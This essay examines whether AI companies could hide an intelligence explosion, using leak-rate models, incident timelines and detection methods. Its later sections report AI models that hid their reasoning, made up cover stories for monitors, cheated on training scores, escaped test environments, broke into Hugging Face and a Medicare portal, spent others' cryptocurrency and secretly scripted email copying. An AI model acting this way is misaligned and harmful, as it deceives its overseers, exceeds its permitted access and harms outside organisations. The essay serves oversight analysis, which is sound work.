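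The study also reports that 17 of the 25 expected internal use, a larger share than half of 20, but the two figures measure different claims. The 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Someone could believe that and still expect companies to sell some version to the public, so the 17 could include people with conditional views. That can't fully explain the difference, because the ten and the six add up to only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release or had no clear position on it.

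The interviewees gave these reasons:

| Reason | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and stopping capabilities from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Public release | 6 |
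| Value of specialised uses outside the company | Public release | 4 |
| Knowledge will spread anyway | Public release | 3 |

One person can appear in several rows, and can mention a reason without finding it decisive. People mentioned reasons for public release 30 times and reasons for internal use 28 times, but more than twice as many expected internal use as public release. Those who expected internal use seem to have found the reasons for it stronger.

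One interviewee, a researcher at a frontier company, expected the FBI to raid any company that kept such a system to itself. Others expected slower measures, such as mandatory evaluations and access for government agencies. The same researcher argued that AI companies know little about most fields other than AI and have "vast incentives" to trade with people who know more. Interviewees who thought knowledge would spread anyway pointed to staff changing jobs, espionage and rivals making the same discovery independently. Rivals could obtain the method in any of these ways even if the company never released the model.

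Company and academic researchers were most clearly divided over whether automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone from a frontier company described regular discussions of the subject at work, whereas one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it. Someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate has less reason to expect a company to give up sales of its models to speed up that research. The company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies can please investors by exaggerating.

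The study can't show how common each view is. Fewer than one in seven invitees took part, and the sample was not random, although the team looked for people who disagreed. Field alone developed the labels, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have applied them the same way. The interviews also took place more than a year before the internal debates that Mills reported.

### Hiding the capability as well

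Most of the interviewees' reasons explain why a company would withhold a model, but not why it would deny having one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, predicts in its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies will hide the capability too. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that the public already learns of frontier capabilities three to nine months late, and expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep the AGI secret for longer while they use it to automate their research.

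Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of an AGI project will fear public backlash, general chaos, and competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they may also fear being shut down or slowed down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. An AGI project could also involve fewer people than earlier secret projects, since the AI would do much of the work.

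*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, adds the fear of nationalisation. A company might expect its government to take over the project, particularly if someone could use the AI to seize power. The post also raises the risk that a hostile state could steal the model and quickly close the gap, if it had enough chips to run it. Announcing a capability makes theft more likely, because thieves learn that the model is worth stealing. It doesn't help anyone distil the model, since distillation requires the model's outputs. A company worried only about distillation could therefore announce its capabilities freely, as long as it kept the model to itself.

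Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the White House about it, even if they have bad intentions. If they didn't and an employee then reported the project, the President might become alarmed and shut it down. If they had already told the President that the technology was dangerous and asked for help keeping it from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also improve the project's security and help discredit leaks. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval.

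This argument depends on how likely employees are to talk. Telling the President creates a risk of nationalisation, and leaders gain less from it if they are confident that nobody will talk, but they have much more to lose by staying silent if they expect a leak within weeks. According to Field, the US government has temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model since the interviews. That gives leaders reason to worry about government action, and could make them keener either to have officials on their side or to keep them out.

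Kokotajlo doubts one of the reasons for secrecy that he attributes to company leaders. He used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out even if the American public doesn't, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. If he is right, secrecy would do less to protect a company's lead than its leaders expect. It could still protect them from protesters and legislators, and leaders who wrongly believe that an announcement would speed up rivals would still want to avoid one. Kokotajlo now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do.

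He also allows that secrecy may be impossible. If AGI had to learn continuously from millions of interactions with customers, for example, a company could hardly train it in secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* judges a secret explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible, and lists the need for customer data among the better objections.

### Whether a company can afford to hold back

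A startup founder in the interview study thought people overestimate the chance that a developer would keep a breakthrough secret. In the founder's view, AI companies want to beat each other, holding a model back is expensive, and companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue.

Anthropic's statements to investors support this. As The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, customers disliked several of its new models that quarter, and OpenAI had an impressive one. A company that held back its best model could slow its own growth in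 the same way.

A developer would also have bills to pay. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. The company either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe it even if it didn't use the computing.

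But these payments are spread over many years, and a takeoff might last only months. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and adjusted operating margin of 11% imply costs of about $15 billion a quarter, and at that rate it could run for a little over two years with no revenue. The true period would be shorter, because its costs are rising fast and the adjusted margin excludes some of them. Even so, lack of money probably wouldn't force Anthropic to release its best model within six months. The founder's argument would be much stronger if the takeoff lasted several years.

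A company with less cash would need investors willing to fund research they couldn't see. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10 billion to $100 billion as its main estimate of the cost of an intelligence explosion, with a possible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. It notes that private investors have funded projects of tens of billions before, including the Channel Tunnel, and that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, though OpenAI had a hugely popular product. Investors may care less about sales if they believe that automated research will decide which company wins. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

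Companies also announce things for reasons that have little to do with this year's sales. The forum post suggests that some founders enjoy building in public, and that a famous product makes hiring easier. Several of Field's interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. Recruitment should become a weaker motive as AI systems take over more of the research and companies need fewer new people, but prestige might remain a motive for longer.

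An announcement can also help a company influence regulation. By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Officials are more likely to act on such a request if they have seen what the systems can do. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, which gives it a further reason to persuade governments to slow everyone down. But the same evidence could lead a government to restrict the front-runner first, and a company that expects this has a reason to stay quiet.

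### Selling a weaker model, or only showing results

A company can keep its best model private and still earn money from it. One PhD student in the interview study expected companies to train a powerful base model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper models for the public. The cheaper models would bring in revenue while using fewer chips. A rival could still distil these public models, but it would be learning from a weaker system.

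*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a company far enough ahead could sell small, cheap models that match its rivals' best, while using most of its computing power for its own research. Customers would see ordinary progress. In the comments, a critic argues that cheap models can already do much of the work of expensive ones, so a slightly more intelligent model may be worth little in a crowded market. The critic offers this as a reason to doubt that a secret project would be profitable, but it also suggests that a company could withhold its best model without losing many customers.

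A developer could also restrict access to its model. The forum post imagines a company selling limited access to a few industries that profit greatly from each skilled person, such as quantitative finance. Some of the people Mills spoke to favoured keeping the most capable models within the leading companies, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version of this in which outsiders would get limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A company that chose its customers this way could charge high prices without helping rival AI laboratories, but some outsiders would know roughly what the model could do.

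A company can also announce a capability without releasing anything. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. A company can impress investors and recruits with results like these without using any chips to serve customers. If a proof can win investors' confidence, sales add less to that confidence, and the company has more reason to keep the model for research.

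Mathematical results are especially well suited to this, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. They can't check a claim that the model has made the company's own research ten times as fast, and that claim would probably alarm regulators and rivals more. Companies might therefore advertise the mathematics and say little about the research speedup, though Anthropic did disclose its staff's fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview.

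According to the 2025 forum post, companies at that time rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. The gap that Mills's sources described in November 2026 would be expected if the incentive had flipped, but also if the companies were being careful. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, partly because they had learned to cheat for higher scores in training. The forum post had suggested that a company running a secret intelligence explosion could give almost the same explanation for not releasing a model, so outsiders would struggle to tell a real safety problem from an excuse.

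An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If either company withholds a model for safety reasons but keeps using it for AI research, it still gets the extra computing and longer lead.

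## How outsiders would find out

A company that keeps its best model in-house still leaves traces. Its staff talk, its data centres draw power, and the model may do things on other people's computers. Most of these traces give outsiders only partial information. A satellite photograph can show that a company has enough chips for a huge research effort, but not whether the effort has worked. A spy may know exactly what the model can do but tell only his own government.

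### Staff who talk

An employee on the team that made the breakthrough knows what the model can do, when it first did so and perhaps how the company trained it. They could tell a journalist about the capability or take the method to a rival when they change jobs. Either leak could happen within hours of the discovery or not at all.

Leaks to journalists tend to be partial. The people who told Mills about the gap between public and unreleased models also said that some of the unreleased ones hid their reasoning or made up a "cover story" for the people checking it. But her article gives no measurement of how much these models speed up research, so readers couldn't tell how big the gap was, and rivals learned nothing they could copy.

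Loyalty, confidentiality agreements or fear may keep employees quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who it said had broken its rules on confidential material (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated a hack by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (posts reprinted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

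In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings could silence other employees, because someone who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired has a reason to avoid all such conversations. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals were already discouraging open disagreement about safety.

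### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that N insiders know a secret and that each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in any month, whatever the others do. The chance that they all stay quiet for t months is

(1 − p)^(Nt)

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.05% chance of leaking it each month, a secret that 1,000 people know has about a 5% chance of lasting six months. If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 86%.

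Nobody has measured p for AI companies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it for three scandals that insiders had exposed. His aim was to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest leak rate consistent with this.

| Scandal | People Grimes counted as insiders | Years until exposure | Chance that one insider leaks in a year |
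|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| The FBI's unreliable forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

These are yearly rates. A monthly rate of 0.05% is about 0.6% a year, which is roughly 1,500 times Grimes's lowest rate and 24 times his highest. Putting all of them into the simple formula gives very different chances that a secret lasts six months:

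| Chance that one insider leaks in a month | 50 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003% (Grimes's lowest) | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.002% (Grimes's highest) | 99% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 55% |
| 0.05% | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.2% |

The chance that the secret survives depends heavily on p, each person's monthly chance of leaking it, because 1,000 people have 6,000 person-months in which to leak over six months. Doubling p roughly squares the chance of survival, so 5% becomes about 0.25%. In a group of 1,000, a p of 0.01% produces one leak every ten months on average, and a p of 0.1% produces one a month. An outsider would find it hard to tell which rate applies to a particular company.

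Grimes meant his lowest leak rate to be a floor. He counted everyone at the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, although he thought far fewer did. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher. But he studied only secrets that came out, which would make insiders seem more likely to leak than they usually are. He thought his high headcounts had the larger effect. AI researchers also change jobs often and have friends at rival companies, so their rate is probably well above his floor.

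His formula has problems too. In a comment to the journal, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that it fails when the number of insiders changes. Some of Grimes's curves show the chance that a secret has already come out falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes and the journal's editor accepted this, but noted that his main results assumed a constant number of insiders. Another commenter objected that three cases whose rates differ more than fiftyfold can't support any general value of p. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time, but kept the lowest rate.

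The 2016 formula has another quirk that affects secrets lasting only months. Grimes calculates the chance that at least one insider leaks during a year, then uses it as the expected number of leaks per year. That number can't exceed one, so the formula gives a secret at least a 60% chance of lasting six months, even if a million people know it. His 2021 version counts in weeks, which raises the limit to one expected leak a week, while the simple formula above has no limit.

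All these formulas assume that insiders decide independently, but they influence each other and react to the same events. A frightening test result can alarm a whole team on the same day. A published leak can make the next one feel safer, and a dismissal can make everyone more careful. If 5,000 people knew a secret and each had a 0.05% monthly chance of leaking it (p), two or three would leak in a typical month. But Mills had more than two dozen sources for one article, although she may have gathered them over a longer period and some may not have been employees.

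A secret lasts longer on average when insiders share the same mood. Suppose there is an even chance that all 1,000 insiders are cautious, with a p of 0.01%, or that all are alarmed, with a p of 0.09%. The average p is still 0.05%, but the chance of keeping the secret for six months rises from 5% to 28%, and almost all of that 28% comes from the cautious case. In the alarmed case, several people would probably leak, and their accounts would support one another.

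### Fewer people who need to know

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI labour makes secrecy easier. If AI systems did most of the work, a very small team of scientists could direct them, and the systems wouldn't leak information by changing jobs or chatting with friends at other companies. This would weaken a common reason for doubting that a company could hide an intelligence explosion, which is that hundreds of employees would have to know about it.

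Under the simple formula, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 raises the chance of keeping the secret for six months from 5% to 86%. To cancel that effect, each of the 50 would need to be about twenty times as likely to leak, at 1% a month. Grimes also thinks that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

But a company can't reduce the number of insiders by moving people to other projects. If 1,000 people know about the breakthrough on Monday, the 950 who leave the team on Tuesday still know about it. Their knowledge will become outdated, but they can still report that research had sped up enormously. So the team has to be small before the breakthrough happens. Insiders may also include executives, board members, major investors and government officials. With 200 insiders instead of 50, the chance of keeping the secret for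 six months falls to 55%.

The AI systems might also reveal the secret. Suppose the 50 people work with 10,000 AI agents, and each agent has a 0.001% chance per month of doing something that exposes the project. The chance of keeping the secret for six months would then drop from 86% to 47%. If the agents are copies of one model, they probably behave alike, so the real risk could be close to zero or much higher.

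One commenter on the post doubted its premise. He expected steady acceleration and strong competition rather than a sudden jump, and thought the evidence so far was against secrecy. He added that if only one or two companies could produce an explosion, governments would know which ones to police. The post's author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company but look sudden from outside if research accelerated while the time between releases stayed the same.

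A reviewer of the post objected, more practically, that companies change slowly and would respect their employees' wishes. The author gave this little weight if senior leaders wanted the change. The objection matters more if the takeoff is fast, because a company that needed a year to reorganise around AI workers could go through a six-month takeoff with most of its human researchers still involved.

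### Why people might not believe a true report

If a researcher posted online that the intelligence explosion had started and that the company's AI was massively speeding up research, many people would dismiss this as hype, according to the forum post, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Warnings can also look like advertising. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that predictions of extinction can help sell a technology by making it sound extraordinarily powerful. Other people have a financial reason to play down the danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, has called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

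The leak model should account for this disbelief. If outsiders believe one leak in five, a monthly leak rate of 0.05% per insider has the same effect as a rate of 0.01%. With 1,000 insiders, the chance that the secret lasts six months rises from 5% to 55%.

One commenter on the forum post thought that a whistleblower would need actual proof, such as the results of the model's research, logs of it working on its own, or a large amount of internal correspondence. In response, the post's author became more optimistic about whistleblowers and suggested that potential whistleblowers think in advance about whom they would contact and what evidence would convince those contacts. Even if the logs are genuine, a reader can't easily tell whether they show the model's typical work or its best. Evidence of harm outside the company is easier to confirm because outsiders can ask the victims.

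Several sources who agree are more convincing than one, especially if they work for competing companies. Mills's article got a quick response. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, called the situation a crisis, although he is a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities and complained that "powerful" is a vague word. But he had been warning for years that these models were hard to control, so he was ready to believe the article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wanted Americans to hear from the employees directly. Legislators at a public hearing could ask for dates and measurements, which readers of anonymous quotations can't do.

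Outside assessors can be better witnesses because they see the evidence firsthand and have no shares to promote. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* describes how METR staff and a contractor worked in OpenAI's offices for six days after the hack and later published a report. They depended on OpenAI for access and arrived only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has since said it will embed external assessors in the company. A permanent assessor could notice a research speedup much earlier, but the public would learn of it only if the assessor were free to publish.

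### Spies

A foreign intelligence service could learn more than any journalist. Stolen emails might reveal the capability. If the service stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could run the unreleased model, provided it had enough chips. It would also want the training methods so that it could build an improved version.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves can still steal a model's weights even if the company stops using it. METR also accepts that hiding a model's existence provides some protection. Spies might find out within days, but they might also miss the project or fail to convince their superiors that it matters.

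A government whose spies discover a secret project has good reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would warn the company to improve its security. So the public and other governments wouldn't necessarily learn of a project through foreign spying, which the forum post lists as an objection to secret projects.

### Buildings, products and papers

Data centres are hard to hide. The forum post includes a satellite image of one at the Stargate project, in which a football field fills only a small part of one corner. Anyone with such images can watch the construction and estimate how much power and computing the site will have. The images give early warning that a company could run a large research effort, but a data centre that serves customers looks the same as one that runs AI researchers. The author also expects most of the construction to happen before the explosion starts.

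Products reveal much more about capability, but only once the company releases them. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its research then triples in speed. The next release will contain eighteen months of progress at the old pace, a year more than people expected. If the company sells a weaker model instead, people will see nothing unusual.

A decision not to release a model is harder to interpret. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems told CBS News that the model hadn't met the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope. Outsiders had no copy to test, so they couldn't check that claim or find out what else the model could do.

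Research papers and announcements can show what an unreleased model can do without revealing how it works, as the recent mathematical proofs did. The company decides when to publish them, so they may appear months after the model first had the ability. A sudden drop in a company's publications could be a clue to a breakthrough, but companies also stop publishing to protect ordinary trade secrets. Investor documents also provide limited evidence. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware, but this describes something that might happen, so a reader can't tell from it whether a dangerous capability already exists.

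### What the model does outside the company

Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model from what it does. The hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that OpenAI's agents could break into another company. The victim of such an attack may notice within hours, long before any product launch, but may not know that an AI was responsible or which company built it.

Outsiders are more likely to miss quieter actions. OpenAI's models also visited public pages on the websites of two US government agencies, which may have looked like ordinary traffic. In another case, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. CBS News reports that this was one of six incidents OpenAI found during training or evaluation and then disclosed, so the public relied on the company to describe what its systems had done.

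This channel mostly reveals models that someone has failed to contain. A model that stays inside its test environment and does what its owners want could speed up their research without causing an incident. This channel also wouldn't reveal a model that hid its tracks.

### Could an explosion show no outward sign?

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a sudden breakthrough could stay secret. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress through public models and the growth of data centres. But a company might achieve an intelligence explosion almost entirely by improving its software. It would need few extra chips, so outsiders would see no burst of construction, and the company would keep the improved systems internal.

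Apollo illustrates the speed with an example in which better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, but cut it to a ninth when an AI system does the research. Two cuts to a third make a ninth, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. This doubles the speed of progress, though Apollo calls it a tripling. Tripling the speed would cut the computing to a twenty-seventh in a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

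The most promising outside test is to look for computing that public products can't explain. If a company has a million chips and outsiders estimate that its customers need 300,000 of them, the other 700,000 must be used for something else. The forum post raises this possibility but describes it as very difficult, because outsiders would need to know how much computing each model uses and how much people use it. If customers could need between 150,000 and 450,000 chips, the unexplained remainder could be anywhere from 550,000 to 850,000.

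The main problem is that a large remainder is normal, and better estimates wouldn't change that. By Gan's estimate, most of Anthropic's spending on computing already goes to things other than serving paying customers, such as training and ordinary research. If a company moved 200,000 chips from training experiments to running AI researchers, the remainder would stay the same. In a software-driven explosion, the company would get far more research out of the same chips.

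Apollo's argument holds up well against physical signs. Chip counts can help governments decide where to send inspectors by narrowing down which companies could run an explosion, but they can't show that one has begun. The argument is weaker against human sources. Employees have already revealed that powerful internal models exist, and nothing in Apollo's scenario would stop them from doing so again. But insiders can report only what they have measured, and Apollo warns that rapid progress could make tests obsolete faster than researchers can replace them.

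Company accounts would also lag behind the research. Suppose a company's research doubles in speed on 1 January, and it moves chips from its customers to research. The first quarterly accounts to show the change might appear in early May. By then, the company would have done in four months what used to take about eight, and the accounts would show only that it was spending more on research.

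## How long past breakthroughs and incidents stayed hidden

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, formally began in August 1942. A few leaders in the US Congress heard about it in 1944, but most members learned of it along with the public in August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given his Soviet contact in June 1945, a month before the first test.

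Yet the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until August 1949. It had the method, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A rival AI company that stole a training method could face a similar delay if it was short of chips.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept a mathematical discovery from the public for much longer. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. People can then exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ revealed their work in December 1997, 24 years later.

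By then the method was already public. Researchers in the United States had published the general idea in 1976 and an equivalent method in 1977, without knowing about GCHQ's work. Secrecy therefore gave GCHQ a lead of about four years, and for the other twenty years it hid only the fact that GCHQ had found the method first.

Companies have kept large projects secret too. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, mentions Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google began in the spring of 2017. The Intercept, a news site, revealed it in August 2018, when a few hundred employees knew about it. If 300 people knew for 16 months, there was one leak in 4,800 person-months, so each insider had about a 0.02% chance of leaking per month. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have about a 30% chance of lasting six months. But this estimate rests on a single case, which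 is famous because somebody leaked it.

### Dating an AI capability

The start of an AI capability is harder to date because models gain abilities gradually during training, and developers may not test for a particular ability until later. The AI start dates in this table are the end of training, the first use inside the company or a private match, so the abilities probably existed somewhat earlier.

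| Secret | Hidden from | Began | Who revealed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | The public and most of Congress | August 1942 | President Truman, August 1945 | 3 years |
| Design of the plutonium bomb | The Soviet Union | First test in July 1945 | Klaus Fuchs, June 1945 | None |
| GCHQ's public-key method | The public | 1973 | GCHQ, December 1997 | 24 years |
| Google's Dragonfly | The public | Spring 2017 | The Intercept, August 2018 | About 16 months |
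| AlphaGo's first win over a professional Go player | The public | October 2015 | DeepMind, January 2016 | Under 4 months |
| GPT-4 | The public | August 2022 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model | The public | Unknown | Press reports, November 2023; OpenAI, September 2024 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The public | Late February 2026 | Press reports of a leaked draft, late March; Anthropic, 7 April | 4 to 6 weeks |
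| The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | The public | Unknown | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra's possible critical cyber risk | The public | Unknown | OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | The public | Unknown | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Unknown |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. Bill Gates later wrote that in September 2022 OpenAI had shown him the model answering questions from a biology exam. From early February 2023, people who tried the new chat feature in Microsoft's Bing were using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft didn't confirm which model it was until about five weeks later, in March. Rivals took roughly another year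 to release models of similar ability.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Press reports had by then traced the model to Q*. At least ten months passed between the reported discovery and the release, but o1-preview could do far harder mathematics than Q* reportedly could, so much of its ability may have been only months old.

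The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its method. This was fourteen months after the Q* reports but only four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's full reasoning from users to make the model harder to copy. Even so, a working product seems to have helped rivals more than a rumour, perhaps because it proved that the approach was worth a lot of computing.

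In 2026, companies announced several capabilities before they released the models. Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do while offering it only to selected organisations. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber risk from GPT-6 Astra, and it began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September. In October it published hundreds of proofs from its mathematics model, which it still hadn't released when Mills wrote about it in November. OpenAI had done the same in 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in February and held back the full version until November.

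These gaps between announcement and release are different from disclosure lags. Astra's 27 days measure how long the public knew about the risk but couldn't use the model. They don't measure how long OpenAI knew before 7 August. During that earlier period, the company could have used the model for its own research without outsiders knowing.

GPT-4 fits Kokotajlo's guess that the public hears of frontier capabilities three to nine months late, and AlphaGo barely fits. Mythos Preview became public sooner, at least counting from its first use inside Anthropic. The other AI models in the table have no known start date. Three famous cases over a decade make his guess plausible, but they can't show whether the gap is growing. Companies could publish the missing dates themselves. Kokotajlo suggests that once a company's models reach a set score on certain tests, it should post its best internal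 results on a public leaderboard.

### A model that outsiders weren't meant to see

One of the models in the table never had an announcement date. When OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, adds that the prototype drove most of the attack and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

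So outsiders learned that OpenAI had a model better than its public ones because the model broke into another company. Without the attack, they might have heard of it much later or not at all. If "scale" refers to the size of the model, the incident also supports Apollo Research's warning about hidden software progress. In that case, OpenAI had made a more capable model without making a much larger one, and someone counting its chips would have had little reason to suspect it.

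### Incidents in 2026

A company usually learns what its new model can do by testing it, and then decides when to tell people. But it may not discover an incident until months after it happens.

| What happened | Hidden from | Date | Who revealed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attacked Hugging Face | The public | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| The agents were OpenAI's | The public | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
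| OpenAI's test models had already reached the internet | The public | Late May | OpenAI, 26 August | 3 months |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The Australian government | 18 June | OpenAI, 10 September | 12 weeks |
| The same break-in | The public | 18 June | Prime Minister Albanese, 23 September | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests | The public | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 4 months |
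| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in tests | The public | May | Google, confirming a press report, 18 September | About 4 months |
| An OpenAI model spent someone else's cryptocurrency | The public | 26 June | OpenAI, mid-October | Almost 4 months |
| An OpenAI grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports | The public | 6 October | OpenAI, by 16 October | 10 days at most |
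| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but didn't run them | The public | Autumn | OpenAI, 18 November | A few weeks |

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared within days of the attack because the company's monitoring had caught it, but the company didn't know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask if it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

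If Hugging Face's monitoring had failed, this call would still have alerted the company a week after the attack ended. The earlier warning signs took much longer to become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were escaping their test environment and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI published these facts on 26 August, 60 days after the second alert. A company can therefore disclose an incident quickly but initially leave out the facts that would most interest a regulator.

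### Where the time went in the Medicare case

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public didn't find out for 97 days. The agent read some files that weren't public, though the government found no evidence that it had seen personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct who knew what.

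- For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the break-in. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs.
- For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government didn't. OpenAI then emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- For the last 14 days, parts of the Australian government knew and the public didn't. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and until 15 September to confirm the fault. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

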